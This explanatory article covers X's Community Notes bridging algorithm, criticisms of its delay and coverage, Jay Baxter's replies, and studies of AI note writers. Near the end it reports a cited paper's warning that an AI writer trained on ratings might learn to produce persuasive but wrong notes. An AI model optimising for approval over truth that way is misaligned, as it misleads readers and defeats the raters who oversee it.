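# Criticisms of the Community Notes agreement rule and Jay Baxter's public replies

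## How the agreement rule works and why Baxter's team chose it

Community Notes is a feature of the social network X, formerly Twitter, that lets users write short corrections or added context for other people's posts. Volunteers rate each proposed note, and X displays it beneath the post only if raters who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. This agreement rule is usually called bridging. Critics object that notes come too late, miss most viral falsehoods and stay hidden when accurate but contested, and that biased or organised raters can block them. Jay Baxter, the engineer who led the machine-learning work behind the rule, and Keith Coleman, the product executive who started the programme, have made many of the public replies.

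*The Making of Community Notes*, a November 2024 interview with Baxter, Coleman and colleagues in the magazine *Asterisk*, traces the project to late 2019, when Coleman was looking for an alternative to Twitter's internal moderators and its partnerships with professional fact-checkers. Both often took days to assess a claim and could cover few claims, and many users did not want a technology or media company to decide what was misleading. The pilot, Birdwatch, opened in January 2021 with 500 participants on its first day. Notes appeared only on a separate site because the team had no idea what people would write. The company later renamed the programme Community Notes and opened it to a worldwide audience at the end of 2022.

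In *Birdwatch* (2022), Wojcik, Hilgard and six colleagues, including Coleman and Baxter, described the rule's algorithm, published its formula and tested the notes it selected on Twitter users.

### From proposal to status

Someone who wants to add a note saying that a viral war photograph is several years old must first become a contributor. That requires six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026). New contributors can only rate notes. Their rating score rises when a rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't, and they can write notes once the score reaches 5.

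Her note starts with the status Needs More Ratings, and only other contributors can see it. They mark it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and can add reasons. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that, in practice, a note needs about 10 ratings to reach Helpful status and about 5 to reach Not Helpful. Since September 2025, programs called AI note writers have also been able to propose notes through a public interface. Human raters decide on those notes by the same procedure.

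According to the technical documentation that X updated in March 2025, every note that passes the test for Helpful waits at least 30 minutes before it appears on the post, while more ratings come in. The wait can extend to 180 minutes if a separate model predicts that the note would soon lose its status. The note then becomes visible to everyone. The algorithm keeps recalculating as ratings arrive, however, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes how a displayed note can return to Needs More Ratings, or change to Not Helpful, and disappear from the post.

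### The formula

A Helpful rating counts as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. For every rater u and note n, the algorithm models the rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

The first term, μ, is raters' general tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is the individual rater's leniency. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a line centered at zero. Their product raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept, i_n, is the helpfulness that remains after general tendency, individual leniency and shared viewpoint have explained as much of the ratings as they can.

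The algorithm starts with a huge, mostly empty table of how raters judged notes. It searches for the values of all these terms that best reproduce the ratings in it, using a technique from recommender systems called matrix factorisation. It has no labels for who is on the left or the right. Two people end up far apart on the line because they have judged the same notes differently.

The search also penalises large values, a technique known as regularisation. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty on the intercepts at 0.15, five times the 0.03 on the viewpoint factors. The model therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever it can, and a note earns a high intercept only if people at different points on the line rate it helpful. They said they chose this because they valued precision over recall. They would rather hide some good notes than show bad ones, because bad notes would endanger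 the community and the company's reputation.

In the 2022 version, a note became Helpful if its intercept was 0.40 or more, Not Helpful if it was −0.08 or less, and otherwise stayed at Needs More Ratings. The basic test for display now has two conditions. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives them as an intercept (i_n) above 0.4 and |f_n| below 0.5. The second condition excludes notes that lean too far to either side, however high their intercept.

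### A worked example

The pilot had used a plain supermajority: a note needed 84% of its ratings to be helpful. Some round numbers bring out the difference. Ignore regularisation, set μ at 0.2 and every rater's leniency at 0, and divide the raters into two camps with viewpoint factors of +1 and −1. Now let 200 raters from the first camp and 10 from the second judge a note. In the first camp 90% find it helpful, and in the second 10% do. The best fit matches the average rating in each camp:

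0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0.9

0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0.1

Adding the two lines gives an intercept of i_n = 0.3, and subtracting them gives a lean of f_n = 0.4. The lean is within the limit, but the intercept is too low, so the note stays hidden even though 181 of the 210 raters found it helpful. If 80% of the first camp and 70% of the second found another note helpful, that note would be shown.

| | Camp of 200 | Camp of 10 | Overall approval | i_n | f_n | 84% rule | Bridging |
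| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First note | 90% | 10% | 86% | 0.30 | 0.40 | shown | hidden |
| Second note | 80% | 70% | 80% | 0.55 | 0.05 | hidden | shown |

In this simplified case, the intercept is the average of the two camps' approval rates, minus μ, so the size of each camp doesn't affect it. Adding 2,000 raters from the large camp who approved at the same 90% rate would not change the first note's intercept. But if two more of the small camp's ten raters approved, the intercept would rise to 0.4, the threshold. Bridging therefore shifts much of the larger camp's influence to raters in the smaller one.

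The 2022 production system ran the algorithm twice. The first run gave notes provisional labels. The system then dropped raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66% of the time, along with contributors who had written too many poor notes, and ran the algorithm again without them. These filters removed roughly half of the raters. X has since added more models, including some for particular topics and groups of raters. It has also added minimum counts of helpful ratings and filters on the reasons raters give. Andreou and Sirivianos point out in *Two Fault Lines* (2026) that all these models still put viewpoints on a single line.

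The single dimension was meant to be provisional. Wojcik and colleagues had little data, found that a second dimension barely improved the predictions, and expected to add dimensions as the contributor base grew. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model to 212.9 million public ratings and found that a second dimension improves predictions of ratings held back from the fit. They interpret this dimension as trust in institutions, largely separate from left and right. If they are correct, the present system can treat two raters who share a party but disagree about public health agencies as like-minded, and give their agreement on a note little credit.

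The calculation uses only ratings and the reasons attached to them. It has no access to the photograph, the sources or any outside authority, so whether the notes it selects are true depends entirely on how well raters check the facts before rating. Wojcik and colleagues conceded that crowdsourced notes are not guaranteed to be accurate.

### Baxter's case against counting votes

Baxter's first argument is about manipulation. The team had decided to publish both the code and the ratings, so, he told *Asterisk*, "you can't just naively add up the votes". Anyone could work out how many extra votes a note needed and go and find them. The engineers therefore looked at algorithms with some built-in resistance to manipulation, and spent a lot of time on variants of PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by the links between them. According to Baxter, they implemented several candidates,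 compared them on many attributes, and chose bridging because it did best. They also added more specific defences against organised raters.

He also thinks vote counts favour whichever side has more voters. In an April conversation at TED (2026), he said that majority rule would end up showing "really biased notes". The first note in the worked example is the kind he meant.

The 2022 paper contains the team's evidence for preferring bridging to the 84% supermajority rule. In December 2021 the researchers surveyed 7,387 Twitter users, using 38 notes that ranked highly under at least one of eight candidate algorithms. Some respondents saw a misleading post alone and others saw it with a note. Notes that the supermajority rule favoured made people 22% less likely to agree with the post, compared with 41% for notes that matrix factorisation favoured. Respondents also found the bridging notes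 more helpful than those from the baseline methods, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

That survey probably overstates the chosen algorithm's advantage, because the team used it to make the choice, and the best of eight candidates on 38 notes probably did well partly by luck. A further survey in April 2022, with 15,935 users and 46 notes, found that the chosen algorithm had an effect of about 26%. It used a lower cut-off than the one for public display, which may have lowered the figure. It also included no notes picked by vote, so it can't be used to determine how much better bridging was than voting. The ten-point gain among Republicans is more relevant to the rule's purpose, which was to find notes that both sides would accept.

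An outside comparison of note quality was also inconclusive. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) dates the switch from voting to bridging to 28 February 2022 and examines the months before and after. Ten independent evaluators scored 80 notes from each period. The later notes averaged 28.8, against 15.5 for the earlier ones, but in so small a sample the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155). Bridging more clearly reduced the share of notes that received a definite status, Helpful or Not Helpful.

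### Hostile raters as fact-checkers

Baxter claims that polarisation improves the notes. He argued at TED that any note on a divisive subject will have readers strongly inclined to reject it, and that they will check its sources thoroughly before rating it helpful. Notes that pass this check tend to be accurate, cite primary sources and use neutral language. In the earlier *Asterisk* interview he went further, saying that bridging almost works better on polarised topics. Where everyone already agrees, raters will accept a weaker source or a clumsier sentence.

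This is how a procedure that never checks facts could still select for truth, and outside audits have generally found displayed notes to be accurate. The mechanism is harder to confirm, because a rating does not record whether the rater opened the source. It also explains only how notes come to be rated Helpful. A hostile rater can click Not Helpful without investigating. Bertani and colleagues suggest that new contributors have some reason to do this, because they need to build up a rating score and spotting one obvious flaw takes less work than verifying that a source supports a claim. They offer this as a possible explanation for a rise in negative ratings after the switch, but have not tested it. If both accounts are right, the procedure keeps false notes off the site but also blocks a number of true ones, because raters can reject a note without checking it.

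The designers recognized a version of this problem early. Wojcik and colleagues warned that the algorithm needs at least a few people on each side who can agree, and that in an extreme case it might identify good notes only on trivial topics. They added that in practice Birdwatch was producing good notes on contentious political and health questions. Baxter later replied that a note without such agreement is of limited use anyway. His reply is a claim about the purpose of notes, and audits of withheld notes challenge it more strongly than the 2022 surveys could.

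### Public data and no override

The last argument for the rule is about legitimacy. Coleman's original complaint was that people did not trust companies to judge truth, so a system in which X quietly adjusted the results would have defeated the purpose. The algorithm had to run entirely on data that anyone could download, which Baxter described as a huge but valuable constraint. This ruled out obvious ways to work out who normally disagrees with whom, such as looking at likes and posts. Baxter sees an advantage in relying on ratings instead, because they decide which notes appear and so give people a reason to rate according to what they really think.

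Outsiders have accepted the invitation to check. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* reproduced 99.8% of note statuses by running the algorithm independently, and *Request a Note* (2025) reproduced 99.7%. Large-scale tampering with individual results would have produced far more mismatches. This is good evidence for Baxter's claim that X runs the published code, but it doesn't show whether the raters are sincere or the notes are true.

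The team also gave up the power to intervene on individual notes. Lucas Neumann, the product designer, told *Asterisk* that X has no button to promote or demote a note and had never changed the status of one. The company either runs the whole system or takes it down. Coleman explained that when something goes wrong, "it's not a problem with a note, it's a problem with the system". The one exception he gave to this practice was for notes that break the platform's rules. At TED he said that people do call and email to demand removals, and that having no override makes these demands simple to answer. X also tells users on its help page that its teams cannot edit or modify notes.

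The commitment covers individual notes, but X still writes most of the scoring code, sets the thresholds and decides which raters the filters exclude. A change to any of these can alter the status of many notes at once. Outsiders can inspect such changes and submit their own code, some of which X has adopted. But a contributor whose accurate note stays hidden can appeal only to other raters.

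## Measurements of delay: how long notes take and how much spreads first

Published estimates of how long notes take range from about 16 hours to 14 days, even though the researchers all used X's public data. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), found a median of 15.6 hours between an English-language post and its note. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) reported a mean of 65.7 hours. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) reported in 2025 that the average had fallen from over 100 days in 2022 to 14 days, and Fortune (2025) repeated those figures in a story about notes that never appear.

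### Why the figures differ

The first two figures are compatible. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues also calculated a median of 15.3 hours, almost the same as ISD's. Their mean is four times as high because some notes arrive days or weeks late. If nine notes take 15 hours each and one takes three weeks, the median is 15 hours and the mean is about 64. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap between the mean and median in earlier data. For German-language notes, the Institute for Democracy and Civil Society (2025) found a median of 19 hours.

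The median delay is more useful than the mean for questions about viral spread. A note that takes three days and one that takes three weeks both arrive after most people have seen the post, but the three-week note raises the mean far more.

| Source | Period | What the clock measures | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chuai and colleagues | Oct 2022–June 2024 | Post to visible note | 61.4 hours | 18.1 hours |
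| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Jan 2023–May 2025 | Post to first Helpful note | 65.7 hours | 15.3 hours |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Jan 2023–May 2025 | Writing of note to Helpful status | 21.7 hours | 6.2 hours |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | March 2024–March 2025 | Post to visible note | – | 15.6 hours |
| DDIA | Early 2025 | Submission of note to definite publication | 14 days | – |

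DDIA's figure is inconsistent with the others. It measures the delay from when someone submits the note, not from when the post goes up, so it should be shorter. But it is about 15 times the 21.7 hours that Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found for the same stage.

The most likely explanation for DDIA's figures is a rule that locks a note's status two weeks after the note is created. DDIA timed notes until publication "in a definite way". If that means until the lock, nearly every recent note would take about 14 days, even if readers had seen it within hours. The rule would also explain the figure for 2022. X introduced it in January 2023 and applied it to older notes, so a note from the previous summer would seem to have taken months. This is an inference from the dates, and DDIA has not stated it. If it is correct, the drop from 100 days to 14 reflects the rule change and is little evidence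 that notes were published faster.

The medians also don't clearly show whether notes became faster. ISD compared its median of 15.6 hours with an earlier finding of 14.3 hours, from data beginning in December 2022, and suggested that the delay might have grown. But Chuai and colleagues found a median of 18.1 hours over much of that earlier period, so the differences between datasets are as large as the supposed trend. All these figures exclude posts that never received a visible note.

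Evidence from crises is thinner still. ISD examined 50 widely seen posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. Only five had a visible note, and the median delay for those five notes was 46 hours. Coleman, speaking from memory, gave a median of "about five hours" for the first days of the Israel–Hamas war, but didn't say what starting point he was measuring from.

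### What a note does to a post's spread

Chuai and colleagues collected minute-by-minute repost counts for the first 36 hours of 237,677 English-language posts on which contributors had proposed notes. Together, the posts had more than 431 million reposts.

The researchers used a smaller set of 40,968 posts to estimate the effect of notes. They paired each post that received a visible note with a similar post that did not, matching them on features such as the author's followers and the post's topic. They then used a difference-in-differences design to compare how reposting changed in the two groups between the hours just before the note appeared and the 12 hours after it. Notes reduced reposts by 62.0% on average, and the effect grew from 38.6% in the first hour to 68.2% in the twelfth.

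Reposting in the two groups had followed parallel trends before the notes appeared, and a placebo test found no extra drop among posts without notes. The notes therefore probably reduced reposting, though matching can't rule out every hidden difference between the groups. For example, replies debunking a post might both help a note win agreement and discourage people from sharing the post.

Notes also reduced later reposts more when they appeared early, by 68.0% at 4 to 8 hours after the post and by 46.1% at 20 to 24 hours. A late note therefore has fewer reposts left to prevent and prevents a smaller share of them.

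Slaughter and colleagues, whose work Miller and colleagues cite as evidence that notes are effective, studied about 40,000 posts from 2023. They estimated how a post would have spread without its note by using a synthetic control, which is a weighted combination of other posts. After a note appeared, reposts fell by 45.7% and views by 14.0%. Over the posts' entire lives, the reductions were only 11.4% and 5.7%.

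Notes reduced later reposts by 46% but total reposts by only 11% because many reposts came before the note. Suppose a post would receive 100 reposts without a note, and 80 of them come before the note appears. Halving the remaining 20 prevents 10 reposts, so the total falls by 10%. Dividing Slaughter and colleagues' average reduction in total reposts (11.4%) by their average reduction after the note (45.7%) gives 0.25, which implies that roughly three-quarters of reposts came before the note.

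At TED, Baxter said that reposts drop by "about 50 percent" after a note is applied. Both studies support this, but the figure doesn't cover reposts made before the note appears. He also showed a chart of a post whose views rose steeply and then almost stopped once the note appeared, and he called the post typical. Views fell by 14% on average, which suggests that notes cause much less of that flattening than the chart implies. Most viral posts slow down within a day or so anyway.

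Authors often delete posts that receive notes, another effect that repost counts don't capture. Chuai and colleagues found that a visible note raised the odds of deletion by 103.4%. Baxter has mixed feelings about these deletions. He would rather people saw the post with its note than saw neither, because they will probably see the same false claim somewhere else.

### The half-life dispute

When Baxter and colleagues spoke to *Asterisk* in 2024, the interviewer cited a preprint from Chuai's group for the claim that a tweet gets half its impressions in the first 79 minutes. Baxter replied that this figure covers all tweets, and that the median tweet gets little engagement. He said the half-life of a typical viral tweet is "many times longer". Coleman added that posts with notes usually draw a lot of viewers for up to 24 hours.

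In the September 2024 paper by Chuai and colleagues, posts that received visible notes took an average of 6.25 hours to collect half of the reposts they got in their first 36 hours. Baxter was right that 79 minutes is the wrong figure for these posts. The 6.25-hour figure is more relevant and nearly five times longer, although it counts reposts rather than impressions.

But the median note in the same dataset took 18.1 hours, or almost three half-lives. If the rate of reposting halved every 6.25 hours, about 87% of all reposts would come before such a note. The critics' conclusion therefore still holds after their statistic is corrected. Chuai and colleagues used the longer half-life and still judged that notes were unlikely to meaningfully affect a post's total reposts.

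### Fact-checkers, fast notes and copies

Baxter also replies that professional fact-checks often take days, while notes usually take hours. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues disagree, calling the delay of notes comparable to that of fact-checkers, who take up to four days on average according to the paper's sources. They base this on the mean delay of 65.7 hours, but their median of 15.3 hours fits Baxter's description of the usual case. Notes are therefore probably faster than fact-checks, but a note can appear two days before a fact-check and still miss most of a post's spread.

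He also said at TED that notes can appear on a new post in about 20 minutes. Social Media Today quoted X's best case as 18 minutes and 20 seconds after the post, so the claim has some basis. But it seems to conflict with the minimum 30-minute wait in X's March 2025 documentation, unless X has since shortened the wait or made exceptions.

*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a US think tank, measured how long notes took to get their first Helpful or Not Helpful status. Among human-written notes that received one between September 2025 and March 2026, only 16.3% did so within two hours of being written.

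Baxter's point about copies is better. Some contributors can write a note about an image or video instead of a single post, and once raters find it helpful, X shows it on every post that uses the same file. This is called media matching. Baxter objects that per-note statistics from the public data often leave these matches out. The studies of delay leave them out too, because they pair a note only with the post it was written about.

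Measuring delay per post instead of per note could make a large difference. Suppose a media note takes 15 hours to appear, and people then put the same video in nine new posts. The delay is 15 hours if calculated per note, but the median is near zero if calculated per post, because nine of the ten posts get the note almost immediately. If the first post drew most of the views, neither figure describes what readers experienced. Baxter and Coleman gave no figures for how many views the matched copies receive. Coleman suspects that media notes have stopped many false memes from going viral, but concedes that this is hard to test.

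X also sends a notification with the note to people who engaged with a post before the note appeared. This may correct some of their beliefs, an effect that repost counts would not measure. The notification doesn't undo earlier reposts, and people who read the post without engaging with it don't receive one.

### Faster scoring

In October 2024 X introduced Lightning Notes. The system had been recalculating scores every three to five hours, and Coleman said the interval would soon be minutes. According to Poynter (2024), the change came just ahead of the US election.

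The typical delay shows little sign of improvement after the change. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found a median of 6.2 hours between a note being written and reaching Helpful status, using data mostly from before the change. Purnell found a median of 6.3 hours for human notes a year or more after it. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Purnell also counted notes that became Not Helpful, but a large improvement should still have been visible.

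Contributors need time to find and rate a note, however often the system recalculates. But about two-thirds of the average delay comes before anyone writes the note, when there is nothing to score. The mean delay is 65.7 hours from the post and 21.7 hours from the writing of the note.

X announced a pilot of another scoring change in November 2025, after public criticism that notes were too slow. Over the months that Purnell studied, the median time to a first status fell from as much as 7.5 hours to about 5. Purnell suggests this was because raters were getting used to notes written by AI, but that doesn't explain why the time for human notes also fell, though more slowly. The new scoring may have helped, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from that of raters getting used to AI notes.

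### AI note writers

AI note writers address the earlier part of the delay, and Baxter presented them at TED as the main way to make notes faster. Miller and colleagues, the team that runs Community Notes, report that the daily number of Helpful notes rose 86% between September 2025, when AI writers began, and September 2026. That figure combines human and AI writers and includes the effect of anything else that changed during the year.

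The team's own program, the Community Writer, produced 52% of Helpful notes in June 2026. It used only 22% of ratings, partly because it deletes its notes when early ratings are poor. On posts where another writer also proposed a note, the program proposed its note first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted.

A note proposed first doesn't necessarily reach readers first, because it still has to collect ratings and pass the bridging test. Purnell found that AI notes got through this stage no faster than human ones, with medians of 6.0 and 6.3 hours, a difference that was not statistically significant. A smaller share of AI notes finished within two hours, 12.7% compared with 16.3% of human notes. An AI note proposed early can keep its head start, but it doesn't gain more time during rating.

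Miller and colleagues also report that the Community Writer's notes received 55% of all views of Helpful notes, slightly more than their share of the notes, and attribute this to speed. Another explanation is that the program uses a model to pick posts likely to earn a Helpful note, and posts with few viewers rarely earn one.

AI writers also have to wait for posts to reach them. X builds their feeds from users' requests for notes and other signs of doubt, such as users asking X's chatbot Grok whether a post is true. In June 2026 the median post was about three hours old when it entered the largest feed and ten hours old when it entered the smallest. Adding three hours to Purnell's six gives about nine hours from post to status, but this is only a rough estimate because medians don't add exactly. Nine hours would be an improvement on 15, but it is still longer than the 6.25 hours in which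 a noted post collects half its early reposts.

In an outside test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared 1,614 notes from the researchers' own AI writer, which ran on X from November 2025 to January 2026, with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI note. Li and Bakker attribute the AI's delay to X's rule that AI writers can see a post only after enough users have flagged it.

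This need not contradict the 60% figure. The Community Writer draws on the largest feed, which posts enter early, while other AI writers submit 64% of their notes on posts from the smallest feed. An AI writer must earn access to the larger feeds through its record of Helpful notes. Miller and colleagues therefore report the speed of one well-established writer, which newcomers may not match.

Raters of all political leanings rated Li and Bakker's AI notes higher than human notes, though the difference was smallest among raters on the right. Only 13.1% of the AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 18.0% of the human notes, but the AI notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and the algorithm holds down the scores of notes with few ratings. When the researchers counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.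 Li and Bakker have both written papers with Baxter, so they are not complete outsiders, but they published their method and used public ratings.

Purnell compared all AI notes with all human notes and found that 18.0% of the AI notes were rated Helpful, against 8.9% of the human notes. That comparison favours AI more, partly because AI and human writers write about different posts. Both evaluations found that raters were more likely to mark AI notes as unnecessary, often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion.

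*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), which Baxter co-wrote with Li, Bakker and others, listed several risks before the first AI writers started: the volume of AI notes might overwhelm raters, human writers might lose interest, and notes might converge on one bland style. The first two had not clearly happened by March 2026. Purnell counted 304 ratings for each Helpful AI note, against 908 for each Helpful human note, and human writers were still producing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month.

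The paper also warned that a program trained to earn good ratings might learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. The Community Writer's developers trained one of its models in this way, using data on which notes people had found helpful. High ratings can't rule this problem out, because they are what the program learned to produce. Li and Bakker found that their AI notes cited more credible sources than human notes did, but a note can cite a good source and still misstate its contents.

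## Audits of coverage: false posts without notes and accurate notes withheld

Studies of delay leave out every post that never received a visible note. To count those posts, auditors collect posts that someone has judged false or misleading and check how many display a note. The resulting estimate of coverage depends heavily on which posts they collect, because nobody has a complete list of the false posts on X from which to draw a random sample.

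### The 2024 audits

In the week before the 2024 US presidential election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that X had sued, published an audit called *Rated Not Helpful*. The researchers took more than a million notes from X's public data and kept those from January to August 2024 that mentioned elections or voting. They then selected the 3,192 posts that each had more than 150 ratings across their notes, and judged 283 of these posts to be in English and misleading about US elections or candidates.

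The researchers counted a note as accurate if it explained why the post was wrong, cited a reputable source and agreed with an independent fact-check. X displayed no note on 209 of the 283 posts, even though each had at least one proposed note that met this standard. Those posts had 2.2 billion views. X displayed a note on only 20 posts.

The 74% figure (209 of 283) is a share of posts, though CCDH described it as the share of accurate notes that went unseen. Of the remaining 74 posts, 20 had visible notes and 54 presumably had no accurate note. If so, and if the 20 visible notes were accurate, X withheld an accurate note from 209 of the 229 posts that had one, or 91%.

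The judgement that a post was misleading is easier to question. Some posts made checkable claims, such as that 42 of the 50 states don't require photo ID to vote. Others were about motives or risks, such as "The Dem Party goal is to import voters". A rater might accept every fact in a note on the second post and still see the note as an argument against an opinion. The sample also left out posts with no proposed notes and posts whose notes had few ratings, so it is good evidence about contested election posts but not about false posts in general.

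Science Feedback, a non-profit that reviews scientific claims, examined 894 posts for *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed*. The posts came from a database that fact-checkers had built around the June 2024 European Parliament elections, and fact-checkers from 22 countries had found that they contained misinformation. Researchers opened each post on 7 November 2024 and found no visible action on 615 of them, or 68.8%. Another 174 had disappeared, 86 had a note, and 19 had only an "out of context" label.

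These posts had been up for months, so slow notes can't explain the result. Baxter's objection that public data omits many media matches doesn't apply either, because the researchers looked at the posts themselves. But some of the missing posts may once have had notes, since people often delete posts that receive notes. Of the 720 posts still online, 12% had a note.

The fact-checkers had chosen which posts to review and upload. Science Feedback offered two explanations for the missing notes: X users may ask for notes on different posts from those fact-checkers choose, or the notes may fail to win agreement across political divides. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations because Science Feedback did not record whether anyone had proposed notes on the posts.

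### The 2026 midterms

In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, said X had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the US midterm elections. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), gave the number of posts with notes as 13. Together, these figures imply a sample of 188 or 189 posts.

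The 93% figure refers to posts, despite NewsGuard's wording. International Business Times UK reported in *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) that posts spreading 23 of the 27 falsehoods, or 85%, went unflagged. The 13 posts with notes therefore seem to have covered only four claims. Posts that repeat the same claim are likely to have similar outcomes, so the sample is less informative than 188 unrelated posts would be.

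NewsGuard decided which claims were false. One was a conservative commentator's claim that New York and California had made it illegal for voters to show ID, but neither state has such a rule. Elon Musk, X's owner, had spread at least four of the false claims in posts that had no note. X did not respond to AFP's request for comment.

EconoTimes pointed out in *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) that AFP did not give the sample size, the dates or the method of calculation. The published figures also don't show how many of the posts had proposed notes. NewsGuard was sceptical of crowdsourcing before this audit. Its co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, said in a 2024 story in The Spokesman-Review that it was unlikely to work on the "increasingly tribal interpretation of news".

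### One false claim in Los Angeles

Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours over several cycles, examined a single claim in detail. She does not oppose the programme and has been a rater since 2022. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes the AI note writer she has also built.

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, posts claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late count. The Associated Press's automated feed had added votes for one group of candidates about 60 seconds before it added votes for the group that included Pratt, and someone took a screenshot in between. Across the two updates Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

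In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) used public data downloaded on 10 June to identify 60 proposed notes on 29 posts, which together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes correctly rejected the claim, and many cited the county's official results. Eight others defended it. None of the 60 reached Helpful status.

The notes had plenty of ratings. NoteTracker, a Toronto Metropolitan University dashboard that distinguishes notes with too few ratings from deadlocked ones, classified nearly all of them as deadlocked ("No Consensus"). The evidence against the claim was also unusually clear, since it was contradicted by both the county's records and the US attorney in Los Angeles, who worked for the Trump administration's Justice Department. These notes are therefore hard to dismiss as attempts to correct an opinion, though one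 might dismiss some of CCDH's examples that way.

DiResta concludes that party-line disagreement can block a basic fact-check. She didn't break the ratings down by viewpoint, so she is inferring this from the deadlock and the subject. She also relies on one case, which she chose because the system had failed, so it can't show how often such failures happen.

| Audit | Posts | How the posts were chosen | With a visible note |
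| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCDH | 283 | Misleading election posts whose notes had over 150 ratings | 20 (7%) |
| Science Feedback | 894 | Posts that European fact-checkers had reviewed and logged | 86 (10%) |
| NewsGuard | About 188 | Posts spreading false claims about the midterms | 13 (7%) |
| DiResta | 29 | Posts making one false claim, with at least one proposed note | 0 |

The audits' percentages are close, but they do not measure coverage across the whole platform, because every audit concentrated on political claims. They show that coverage of widely seen election falsehoods was poor in both 2024 and 2026. Coverage was still poor at the time of NewsGuard's audit, even though AI note writers had by then helped to nearly double the daily number of Helpful notes.

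### Why notes stay hidden

DDIA reported in 2025 that more than 90% of proposed notes are never published. That share can be high even when coverage is good, because people often propose several notes on one post. In the Los Angeles case, X could have shown an accurate note on each of the 29 posts and still left 31 of the 60 notes unpublished.

A note may stay hidden because it is poor, because too few people rated it, or because raters disagreed. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of notes with the status Needs More Ratings in June 2026 had fewer than 10 ratings, roughly the minimum for Helpful status. Many of these notes would have reached few readers even if shown, since contributors can propose notes on posts that few people see. Some have few ratings because contributors who didn't find them helpful chose not to rate them.

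Among human-written notes that had at least 10 ratings or a definite status, 10.4% were Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful. The remaining 80.6% had enough ratings but no verdict. Combining these figures with the 54% gives a rough picture of what happens to 100 proposed notes:

- X shows about 5.
- Raters reject about 5 as Not Helpful.
- About 49 have too few ratings.
- About 41 have enough ratings but no verdict.

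This is an estimate because the 54% includes AI notes, which receive fewer ratings. Among human notes, the share without enough ratings is probably lower and the share without a verdict is probably higher.

The last group contains both mediocre notes and divisive ones. In the simplified model from the worked example, with μ at 0.2, a note has an intercept of 0.3 whether 50% of each camp finds it helpful or 90% of one camp and 10% of the other do. Both notes stay at Needs More Ratings, but the first is mediocre and the second may be an accurate note that one side rejects. Only the viewpoint factor distinguishes them, so the overall share of notes published can't show how many good notes the rule blocks.

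A shortage of ratings seems to be the main problem in some smaller languages. Science Feedback counted 2.44 notes per 1,000 X users in Denmark over about ten months of 2024, but 0.13 in Greece and 0.08 in Hungary. Andreou and Sirivianos found that notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. X published 7.76% of the Greek notes, compared with 10.85% overall. After they adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%, so the bridging rule treated these notes much like any others.

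Disagreement matters more on contentious subjects in widely used languages. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes by keyword and found that X had published 27.2% of those about scams and fraud, compared with 9.0% on COVID and vaccines, 7.4% on elections, 6.7% on immigration and 6.3% on Israel and Gaza. The categories are crude, and the scam keywords, for example, include "fake" and "hoax". Poynter found a similar pattern in a sample of election-related notes from 2024. The posts with the most notes were about celebrity endorsements, which are easy to check and fairly uncontroversial, while many checkable claims had no notes.

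### Splits over trust

Raters can also split in ways that don't follow party lines. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second dimension of disagreement, which they interpret as trust in institutions, and tested how it relates to publication. From notes with at least 100 ratings, they selected the fifth that divided left and right least, then sorted these by distance from neutral on the second dimension. X had published 71.5% of the notes in the fifth closest to neutral and 11.7% of those in the fifth farthest away.

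A note on vaccine safety might be rated helpful by 90% of people who trust health agencies and 10% of people who don't. If both groups are spread evenly across left and right, approval would be 50% on each political side. The present model would give the note an intercept of 0.3 and a viewpoint factor near zero, as it would a mediocre note. A model with two dimensions would record the split over trust, but the intercept would still be 0.3 and the note would stay hidden.

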